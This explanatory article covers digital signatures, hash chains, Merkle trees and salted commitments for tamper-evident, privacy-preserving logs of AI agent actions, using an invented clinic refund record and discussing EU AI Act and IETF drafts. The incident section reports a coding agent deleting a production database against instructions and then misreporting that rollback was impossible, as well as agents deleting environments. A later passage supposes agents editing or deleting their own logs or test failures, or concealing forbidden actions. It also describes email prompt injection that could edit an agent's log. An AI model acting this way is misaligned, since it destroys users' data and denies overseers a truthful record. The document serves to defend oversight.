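# Digital signatures and privacy protection for monitoring records of AI agents

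## What monitoring records contain and how cryptography protects them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out, such as querying a database, sending a message or paying a bill. A monitoring record describes one such action, with its inputs, result, time and any approval. If a customer later disputes a payment, the record is often the only evidence of what the agent did, and the organisation that runs the agent usually holds it. Somebody may have altered the record, and it may contain account numbers, medical details or passwords that the person checking it has no right to see.

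Regulation is making such records more common. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for another. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them.

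### One record from a clinic

Consider an invented clinic whose billing agent writes 1,024 records a day. Record 417 on one Thursday describes a refund.

| Field | Content | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 417 | No |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Not alone, though next to an appointment book it can point to a patient |
| Agent and model version | billing agent 3.2, model release 2026-09 | No |
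| Tool | `issue_refund` | Rarely |
| Arguments | account 204518736; $240.00; "charged twice, dermatology visit, 3 November" | Yes: identifies the patient and reveals a health matter |
| Result | paid, bank reference RF-88213 | Yes: the bank can trace it to the patient |
| Approval | supervisor S-14, 10:41:52 UTC, for this account and amount | Yes: personal data about an employee |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) defines eight fields for a monitoring record: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, the human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the documents and tool outputs the agent had consulted, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. The proposed action and the executed command have separate fields because software may change or block the action before it runs.

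The sensitive fields are mostly the ones an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. Suppose the clinic requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200. Deleting the arguments and the approval from record 417 would protect the patient and the supervisor, but an auditor could no longer check whether the agent followed the rule. Many real logs already lack fields that auditors need. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports on an earlier study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals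 and never included timestamps.

### Who writes, keeps and reads the records

The harness writes the monitoring records. Shah and Kathrotia use "harness" for all the code that runs between calls to the model. This code reads the tool call the model proposes, runs it, returns the result and logs the step. The operator, here the clinic, deploys the agent and normally stores the records. Billing staff read them to look up a refund, and developers read them to find bugs. An auditor is anyone outside the agent's team who checks the records later, such as a regulator, an insurer or a court's expert. The patient, the supervisor and anyone named in a document the agent opened may be described in the records, but they seldom see them.

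So the operator's own harness produces the evidence by which others will judge the operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, propose dividing the record-keeping. The user's system records requests and approvals, the agent records its decisions and actions, and each outside service records what it carried out. They also separate the store from the agent, because an agent that records itself may produce useful operating data, but its owner could later disown those records when a third party relies on them as evidence. In the clinic's case, the payment processor has an entry for the $240 that the clinic's harness did not write.

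### How they differ from server logs

A line in a web server's log typically holds a time, a network address, the page requested and a status code. Financial systems' logs also contain little detail. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that they tend to capture only the event "payment executed", without the request or the approval behind it. Agent records have to contain more explanation, much of it in free text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

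Not everyone agrees that monitoring records should include the agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out seems reasonable for a billing dispute, where most questions can be answered from the proposed action, the approval and the payment. But an investigator who wants to know why the agent picked the wrong patient would badly need the reasoning.

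Passwords and access keys can also spread more widely in an agent than in a conventional application. A conventional application confines a secret to a dedicated secrets manager and a few trusted processes, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out, whereas an agent can leave copies in its conversation, its execution traces and its messages to other agents. This can happen without anyone typing the secret in. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent that ran a routine command to list the programs running on a machine. One program had a cloud service key in its command line, so the key entered the transcript with the rest of the output. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed add-on packages for agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the credential vulnerabilities they found, because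 agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints back into the model's input.

The best count of credentials in agent logs comes from a single developer. *Soei* (2026) searched five months of that developer's logs and found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 records, from 16 of 45 sessions. Of these records, 44 were people's prompts, 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were tool arguments. Only 208 were high-confidence matches, and they contained five distinct keys, so the total mostly reflects repetition. The repetition is itself a problem, because once an agent has seen a secret it copies it into later messages and commands, and each copy is another record to clean.

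An agent's log can contain sensitive data even when its answer to the user does not. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each. In over 65% of scenarios, sensitive data reached tool inputs or logged reasoning while the user-facing output contained none. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may leak less.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting operating data from software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treat a tool's name as ordinary data, but developers must choose to record prompts, tool arguments and results. For production systems that handle sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing this content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log. This would keep sensitive content out of the clinic's log, but the reference gives only the content's location, so someone with access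 to the store could change the content without touching the log.

### Hashes and commitments

If the log contains a stored file's hash as well as its address, a later change to the file can be detected because its hash will no longer match the logged one. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing `hello` to `Hello` changes the start of the SHA-256 hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the hash of a given text, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash other than by guessing.

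However, guessing is sometimes enough to recover hashed data. Hashing the patient's nine-digit account number hides very little, because there are only a billion possible numbers, and a computer that hashes ten million a second would find the match in at most 100 seconds.

A commitment fixes this with a salt, a long random value that the harness draws afresh each time:

C = H(salt ‖ value)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. With a secret salt of 16 bytes, a guesser must get both the account number and the salt right, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible salts, far too many to try. To open the commitment, the clinic reveals the salt and the value, and the auditor hashes them and compares the result with C. The clinic cannot open C to a different account number, because it would need to find another salt and account number with the same hash.

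### Authentication codes and signatures

A hash on its own has no author. Someone who replaces both the file and its hash leaves no mismatch behind.

One remedy is a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Suppose the clinic and an insurer share the key. The harness attaches a tag to record 417, and the insurer recomputes it. If the two tags match, the insurer knows that someone with the key produced the original. But the insurer can also produce valid tags. If the clinic's copy of record 417 shows $240 and the insurer's copy shows $140, both with valid tags, a judge cannot tell who made which. Giving the judge the key to check the tags would only allow the judge to forge them too.

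A digital signature uses two keys. The harness signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. The insurer, the judge and the patient can therefore all verify record 417, but none of them can fabricate a signed record. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on a four-step scale (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed). They put signing at the top because outsiders can verify a signed log without relying on the system that produced it. An earlier version of the IETF draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), specifies that agents that sign their own records should do so with a key bound to their own identity, "never with a long-lived shared key".

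Whoever holds the private key can sign a second version of a record. If the clinic holds the key, it can do this to record 417, so the protection a signature gives depends as much on who holds the key as on the mathematics.

### Chains and trees

Signing each record separately does not protect the order or number of records. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes $240 to $24 in record 417, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 418. Correcting the copy changes the hash of record 418, which breaks the link to record 419, and so on through all 607 later records of the day.

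That sounds laborious, but a computer recalculates 607 hashes in well under a second. An unsigned chain is evidence only against people who cannot rewrite the rest of the file, or once someone else has kept a later hash. It also has a soft end. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes. The miss was the last event, which has no successor to contradict it. (This is not a 10% error rate. A bare chain always misses a change to its final record.)

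Chains take little computation, and checking one requires no key. Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026) therefore chose a chain with no signature on each record for *PALA-1*, a record format for robots and other machines with limited power. They acknowledge that a single record taken out of its chain proves nothing. To show the insurer that record 417 belongs to the day's log, the clinic would have to hand over the 607 records after it. At 512 bytes each, the size that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, that comes to about 311 kilobytes, nearly all of it about other patients.

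A Merkle tree avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) give an exact definition in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates. Each record becomes a leaf, and each pair of neighbouring hashes becomes a node above them:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of inner hashes as a record. The clinic's 1,024 leaves give 512 nodes on the next level, then 256, and after ten halvings a single 32-byte hash. This hash, called the root, changes if any record changes.

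To prove that record 417 lies under the root, the clinic supplies only the hashes that the auditor cannot work out from that record:

| Step | The supplied hash covers | The auditor's result now covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | record 418 | 417–418 |
| 2 | 419–420 | 417–420 |
| 3 | 421–424 | 417–424 |
| 4 | 425–432 | 417–432 |
| 5 | 433–448 | 417–448 |
| 6 | 385–416 | 385–448 |
| 7 | 449–512 | 385–512 |
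| 8 | 257–384 | 257–512 |
| 9 | 1–256 | 1–512 |
| 10 | 513–1,024 | 1–1,024 |

If the tenth result equals the root, record 417 was in the log. This inclusion proof contains ten 32-byte hashes (320 bytes in total), the record's position and the length of the log. Doubling the log adds one hash, so a log of about a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor still needs a source for the root other than what the clinic says on the day of the dispute.

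The proof can leak private information because its first hash is the leaf of record 418, which concerns somebody else. An auditor who can guess most of that record can use the leaf to test guesses about the rest, just as with the unsalted account number.

### Four properties that people confuse

Zhao and colleagues critique six common claims, including "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof," which combines properties that need separate evidence.

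Integrity means that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it. Hashes, hash chains, hash trees and signatures make changes detectable but do not prevent them.

Completeness means that every relevant action has a record. Suppose the billing agent issues another refund through an old payment script that the harness does not log. No signature check fails, because there is no record to check. Zhao and colleagues prove this limit with two histories that differ only in one forbidden action, which the agent took in one history and its log omitted. The signed entries are identical in both, so no method that reads only those entries can tell the histories apart. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the limit and list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder. The payment processor's own entries could reveal the missing refund, because the agent's omission does not affect them.

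A record may also be false even though it is present and unaltered. Zhao and colleagues construct two log entries for emails that an agent sent. One refers to a permission issued by an authorization server, a separate system that keeps its own log of what people have approved. The other contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface, and the server has no matching permission. Both entries could carry valid signatures. In the clinic, the harness might wrongly record "approved by supervisor S-14" because of a bug, or because a colleague clicked at an unlocked screen, and the signature would preserve the mistake. Judging whether a record is true requires knowing how the harness got its information and whether anyone else saw the same event.

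Confidentiality concerns who can read the record. It is independent of the other three, because signing a record does not hide its contents and an encrypted record can still contain false information.

### Signing a commitment in place of the content

A signature can protect a record's integrity while its text stays confidential, because the signer can sign a cryptographic commitment to the text instead of the text itself. Others can then check the signature without seeing the text.

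For record 417, the harness generates a random salt, hashes it with the arguments to make a commitment, and writes the commitment into the record in place of the arguments. It puts the salt and the arguments in a protected store, then signs the record. An auditor can check the signature, the chain and the inclusion proof without learning the account number. If the refund is disputed, the clinic releases the salt and the arguments, and the auditor hashes them and checks that the result matches the commitment. Because the signed commitment fixes the arguments, the clinic is bound to them as firmly as if it had signed them directly.

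Two of the published designs are built around this separation. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full account of each action in encrypted storage and build the chain and the tree from small records that contain its hash and a few unencrypted fields. Sparysh and Verteletskyi start from the principle that the right to verify is separate from the right to read. A checker can report that a million records contain no break without reading their contents, and the operator can destroy the key to one record's content while the chain continues to verify. *PALA-1* hashes the ciphertext of an encrypted body, which someone guessing the contents cannot reproduce without the key, while *Agent Flight Recorder* hashes the readable text, so it should include a salt where that text is mostly predictable.

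The tool name and time in record 417 are not hidden, so they still reveal that the clinic paid a refund at 10:42, which may be enough to identify the patient to someone who knows who was at the desk. The clinic must also keep the protected store safe, because if it loses the salt or the arguments, it can prove only that it recorded something. If one commitment covers all the arguments, the clinic cannot show the insurer the $240 without also revealing the account number and the dermatology visit. With a separate commitment for each argument, it can open only the amount.

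## Deciding who might alter the records and what must be provable

The protection the clinic's log needs depends on who could change it and what they would gain. A clerk with a billing password can do much less damage than a company that owns the server, the storage and the signing key. The protection needed also depends on what someone will later have to prove, such as that nobody edited record 417 or that a supervisor approved the refund.

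### Cases in which an agent's account was wrong or disputed

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

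In this case, the agent made the false statement in chat, and Lemkin disproved it by testing the database. The agent's explanations of its own conduct were poor evidence, and signing them would not have made them more reliable.

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files to Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. According to Gupta's reconstruction, a command to create a folder failed, the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and the files it then moved to the missing folder overwrote one another. A record of what each command returned would have shown whether this reconstruction was right.

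The third case is closer to the clinic's problem. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December when it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured the access rights. Both accounts may be partly true, since an agent can do damage with permissions that a person should not have given it. But Amazon makes the agent, runs the service and holds the logs, so outsiders have to take its word for what the logs contain.

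None of these three disputes turned on an altered log.

### Four parties who could alter a record

Suppose an intruder steals a clerk's password and gets the billing agent to send a $2,400 refund to the intruder's own account. The intruder could delay discovery by deleting the record of the refund or the records showing which patients' files they opened. The usual defence is to set access rights so that the harness can add records but no ordinary account can edit them. Keeping a copy on another server also makes deletions on the first detectable. Both measures work against an intruder with a clerk's password, but they fail if the intruder gets an administrator's password that opens both machines. The copy also fails if it is a live mirror, because a mirror repeats the deletion.

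Agent software is not especially hard to attack. Nian and colleagues counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, and they treat that figure as a lower bound.

An outsider may be able to alter the records without a password. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent system into five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools they reach. An email inbox is one such tool, but it also supplies text that the agent reads. An attacker can put instructions in that text, and the agent may carry them out with the user's authority. If the billing agent has permission to edit its own log, anyone who can email the clinic may be able to edit that log too.

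The operator often has the strongest motive. If a refund went to the wrong account and no supervisor had approved it, the clinic broke its own rule. Adding "approved by S-14, 10:41:52" afterwards would make it look like an honest slip. Access rights are no obstacle, because the clinic hands them out. Write-once storage, which refuses to change or delete a file before a set date, does better, although some products let a privileged administrator lift the lock. (Amazon's S3 storage has one mode that allows this and one that does not.)

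Even a lock that nobody can remove protects only the file it is applied to. The clinic could write an altered log in a new store and give it to the auditor, who would have no way of knowing that the original existed. A copy on a second server has the same weakness if the clinic owns that server too. The auditor can detect the substitution only if someone other than the clinic kept a fingerprint of the original log from before the dispute began.

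For this sort of reason, the May version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft treats the store of records as only partly trusted. Their design checks the store's contents against records from outside services and, for important actions, against an independent public log. They also list two cases the design does not solve: an outside service that refuses to record what happened on its side, and operators who collude across all the roles. If the clinic and its payment processor agreed to hide a refund, the patient's bank might have the only remaining record of it.

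A supplier may want to hide a fault in its product. Suppose an update to the harness made the agent pay some refunds twice. The supplier could owe the clinic for each duplicate, and it may also run the servers that hold the log. The clinic's access rights do not restrict the supplier's engineers. Sending each record to the clinic's own server as soon as the harness writes it would expose later changes, but not an original record that showed one payment where there were two. To detect that error, the clinic needs the payment processor's records.

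When several suppliers are involved, each has a reason to blame the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund. The September version of the draft lets each agent keep its own store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This is convenient and leaves a copy with the other side, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it requires more trust in each agent's operator than an independent store would.

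An agent can alter its records if it has a command line and its log is an ordinary file on the same machine. Even without anything like a guilty motive, an agent told to free up disk space could delete the log as clutter, and an agent whose training rewarded passing tests might remove the lines that show a failure. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported rare cases in which earlier versions of the model tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take.

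Of the four parties, the agent is usually the easiest to stop. The clinic can run the logging program under a separate account and block the agent's account from writing to the log file. This requires no cryptography, but it fails if the agent has or gains administrator rights, or if the logging program writes down whatever the agent reports. Zhao and colleagues observe that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals, in which case the file permissions only protect the agent's statements about itself.

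### Turning a claim into something an auditor can check

An auditor can't test the claim "A supervisor approves every large refund" as it stands, because it leaves open which rule applies, which refunds it covers and whose records count. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable only when someone has fixed four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The records must also be obtainable. For the clinic, the four things might be as follows.

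- **Policy:** refund rule, version 2. A supervisor must approve each refund above $200, for that account and that amount, before the agent pays it.
- **Actions and period:** all refunds above $200 that the billing agent paid from 1 to 30 November 2026.
- **Records and writers:** the harness's log, the approval system's log, and the payment processor's list of payments.
- **Decision rule:** compare every payment on the processor's list with an approval that came earlier.

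The third item matters most when choosing protection. If the harness writes both the payment and approval records, a signature on each proves only that the harness wrote them. With three separate writers, someone would have to alter three sets of records to hide one refund.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one refund in the period broke the rule. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every refund and that each one followed the rule. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it, because one bad refund is enough even if other records are lost.

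Contradicting the clinic's claim requires care when the violation is that something is missing. A refund with no matching approval shows a violation only if the approval log is complete for the period when a supervisor could have approved it. In an invented case from the same paper, an agent sends an email, the agent's log lists no permission for it, and the permission server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The permission may never have existed, or it may have been recorded in the lost hour, so the verdict for that email is undecidable.

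An operator such as the clinic could exploit this without forging anything. If it deleted the hour of its approval log that contradicted a claim, nobody could tell whether the claim was true. Signatures would not prevent the deletion, although a chain or an outside fingerprint would show that records were missing. The clinic and its insurer would still have to agree in advance, perhaps in the insurance contract, who bears the loss when a record is missing.

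### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts logging duties on both the provider, which develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the clinic's case, the operator is the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
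| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control | The same |

The European Commission's *Article 12* text gives three purposes for the recording: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

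The retention rules are also loose. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, may set a different period, and financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law requires. If the clinic kept record 417 for only six months, it could delete it in May 2027, leaving no record for a patient who complained that June.

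Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed all three articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that Annex I covers, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

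The law does not require signatures. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention signatures, hashes or any other form of tamper-evidence, so a plain text file that records the right events and is kept for long enough would meet their wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs, but it does not cover operators who edit their own logs. An agent that only issues refunds is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list ordinary billing. The clinic's reasons to sign would have to come from elsewhere, such as its insurer, its contracts or the prospect of a lawsuit. Kühlewind and Birkholz also point to financial rules, such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive, that require transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable.

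Some critics think the bigger problem with Article 12 is what people log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper is right that a supervisor's click in record 417 is weak evidence that the supervisor looked at the account number.

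### Standards and official guidance

Technical standards could be more specific than the Act. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, came out as a draft in 2025. A European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission lists a finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues wrote that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging. None of the drafts they could read specifies which records would settle a claim, and neither does Article 12.

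The clearest demand for tamper-evidence comes from the IETF. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents can use existing internet standards to prove who they are and what they may do. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a version known as AIMS. The July text, which Kasselman (2026) and co-authors submitted under the running title *AI-Auth*, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident" and lists what they must contain at a minimum:

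- the agent's verified identity, and the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource, the action it asked for, and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, with its cause

The draft names no method, so a hash chain might satisfy it as well as a signature would. It also leaves the retention period to each deployment's own policy. A "MUST" in an IETF draft binds only those who choose to implement it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's list includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record that the clinic's agent called `issue_refund`, and that the system allowed it, would meet the minimum even if it omitted the account and the $240 amount. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, does ask for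 such arguments in its 2026 list of the top risks for agent applications.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record that fixes the exact bytes of a request before the agent sends it, and a closing record with the hash of the request that the system recorded as sent. An auditor could compare the two to find a payment that changed between approval and dispatch. The proposal is an individual's draft from a vendor, Keel API, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

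NIST, the US standards agency, has concentrated on identity. It launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. In the paper, the centre asked for ideas on how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, but the paper creates no duty to do so. A separate NIST draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models. As Zhao and colleagues note, it leaves whole systems to future work. In the clinic's case, the whole system would include the approval step and the harness.

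Guidance on agents from experts whom Singapore convened in May 2026 goes further. It advises deployers to configure tamper-evidence and protect their logs, and describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. That seems to overstate the EU's requirements, because Article 12 explicitly requires only automatic logging. The guidance fairly reflects expert opinion, but it is not legally binding.

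### Whether debugging logs need signatures

Many developers would find all this excessive. They keep logs to find out why an agent chose the wrong tool, delete them after a couple of weeks, and show them to nobody. Kuehlewind and Birkholz partly accept this objection, since their May draft allows any kind of store where a deployment only needs its records to be available.

Computing time is a weak reason to object. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it. At that rate, the clinic's 1,024 daily records would take about 8.5 seconds. The work of running such a system is a better reason to hesitate. Someone has to guard the keys, replace them, and investigate each failed check, including those caused by software bugs. Signed records are also harder to edit, because removing a password from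 an old record invalidates its signature.

The developers are right about logs that never leave the development team, but nobody knows in advance which log will matter in a dispute. If the billing agent pays the wrong patient, the debugging log may hold the only copy of the document that caused the error. Signing that log after the complaint would prove only what it contained when it was signed.

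A reasonable compromise is to sign records of actions that affect someone outside the team, such as payments, messages and deletions, and leave the rest unsigned. At the end of each day, the harness can put a hash of the whole debugging file into one signed record. This takes almost no computation or storage, and developers can still delete the file on schedule. If they keep it, they can show that it has not changed since the hash was signed, provided that whoever they need to convince can trust the signed record.

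| Threat | Ordinary defence, and its limit | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder with a clerk's password deletes a refund record | Access rights and a separate copy usually suffice | Any change to an old record is detectable |
| Intruder with an administrator's password rewrites the log and its copy | Fails if one password opens both | A fingerprint of the log, kept where that password does not work |
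| Operator adds an approval after a complaint | Fails, because the operator controls the rights and the storage | An outside party holds a fingerprint from before the complaint |
| Operator shows the insurer and the regulator different logs | None of the three helps | Both can compare their log with the same outside fingerprint |
| Supplier edits records on its own servers | A live copy at the clinic exposes later edits | The supplier cannot deny the version it first sent |
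| Supplier's software records one payment where there were two | Fails, because the record was wrong from the start | An independent account of the payments |
| Agent edits or deletes its log | A separate logging account, unless the agent gains administrator rights | The agent can reach neither the log nor the signing key |
| Anyone leaves an action out of the log | None of the three helps | A second writer's records, which an auditor can match against the log |

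## Signing and linking the records

An edit to record 417 can be detected only if a program fixed the record's contents when the refund happened. This program has to run outside the billing agent's control, and it works in five steps.

1. It intercepts the agent's call to `issue_refund` and copies down the arguments, the time and the approval.
2. It adds the hash of record 416.
3. It encodes the result in a canonical form, meaning that a given record always produces the same string of bytes.
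4. It hashes those bytes and signs the hash with a private key.
5. It stores the record with its signature, then hashes the two together for use in record 418.

The last two steps follow these rules, where H is the hash function:

signature on 417 = Sign(private key, H(record 417 without its signature))

link in 418 = H(record 417 with its signature)

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, sets out the same rules as part of a JSON log format for AI agents. The signature cannot cover itself, because it does not exist until the record is signed. The link between records does cover the signature, so replacing the signature later would break the chain.

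### Capturing the action outside the agent

Sharif allows an agent to write its own records only at the two lowest of five trust levels, and asks such agents to declare that they do so in the log's opening record. From the third level up, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. This component could be a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That may be true of a gateway run by an outside company, but the clinic would probably run its own and may well want to hide a bad refund.

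Sharif's first version, published in March 2026, did not specify when to write a record, so a log written entirely after the event could meet it without showing that any policy check came before the action. The August version requires high-risk systems to write a record before each payment and expects another one afterwards. Under that version, the clinic would split record 417 into one record with the approval and the decision to go ahead, and another with the bank's reference. If the harness crashed in between, an auditor would find an authorised refund with no result and could ask the bank about it. However, the recorder itself labels each record as written before or after the action, and a signature check would not reveal a false label, even though the format forbids it.

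### One record, one string of bytes

JSON, the text format that much agent software uses for its records, allows many spellings of the same data. These two lines mean the same thing to most programs:

`{"account": "204518736", "amount": 240.0}`

`{"amount":240,"account":"204518736"}`

Two copies of the same record can have completely different hashes even if nobody has tampered with them, because Python writes a number as 240.0, JavaScript writes it as 240, and some databases reorder the fields. An auditor's check would then fail on an unaltered record. After enough false alarms, a clinic's staff would stop investigating them, and anyone who had altered a record could blame the formatting.

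Sharif requires RFC 8785, a JSON standard that sorts the fields, removes the spaces and fixes how numbers are written. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a binary format with a fixed field order and fixed number encoding. Both leave some problems unsolved. RFC 8785 treats numbers as JavaScript does, so it encodes 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 identically, and long bank references should therefore be stored as text. The name José has two Unicode spellings, one with é as a single character and one with e followed by a separate accent. Standard CBOR does not convert one spelling into the other, although Bindschaedler and colleagues list Unicode among the JSON problems that CBOR eliminates. The harness can avoid most of these problems by storing the exact bytes it signed and never encoding them again.

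It is more dangerous when two different records produce the same bytes. Suppose a harness joined the fields with nothing between them. Account 204518736 and amount 240 would give 204518736240, but so would account 2045187362 and amount 40, and one signature would be valid for both refunds. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, rules this out by requiring that any two different events differ in at least one encoded field. Under that condition Kao proves a limit on forgery:

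P(forged record passes) ≤ k · P(attacker finds a hash collision) + P(attacker forges a signature)

Here k is the number of fields that the recorder hashes separately. With SHA-256 and a sound signature scheme, both terms on the right are negligible. The proof assumes that the attacker does not have the private key.

Sharif's format also has a privacy flaw. It replaces a tool's arguments with their plain SHA-256 hash. Someone who knew the amount and the wording in record 417 could find the account number by hashing the arguments with each of the billion possible numbers, although the draft states that nobody can reverse such a hash. The format therefore needs a salted commitment instead of the plain hash.

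### Changing the $240 refund

Suppose someone who can write to the log, but does not have the private key, wants record 417 to show $24.

| Change to the log | Unsigned chain | Signed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit record 417 only | Link in 418 fails | Link in 418 and signature on 417 fail |
| Edit 417 and recompute every later link | Nothing fails | Signatures on 417 to 1,024 fail |
| Delete record 417 only | Link in 418 fails | Link in 418 fails |
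| Edit record 1,024, the last of the day | Nothing fails | Signature on 1,024 fails |
| Delete record 1,024 | Nothing fails | Nothing fails |
| Delete records 417 to 1,024 | Nothing fails | Nothing fails |

Hashing requires no secret, so an intruder can rewrite an entire unsigned chain and recompute its links so that it still verifies. In the signed chain, each signature covers the link to the previous record. Recomputing the links therefore invalidates 608 signatures, none of which the intruder can replace without the signing key.

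Signatures don't help with the last two rows. If an intruder deletes record 1,024, the signature on record 1,023 is still genuine, and nothing in that record shows that another followed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same result from a short test of a signed chain. The checks caught a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or argument hash. They missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded the chain's expected length.

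Sharif ends each session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash covering the whole session. An intruder can delete the closing record too, so monitoring software should flag any session without one. A crash also leaves a session without a closing record, so its absence does not prove that someone deleted it.

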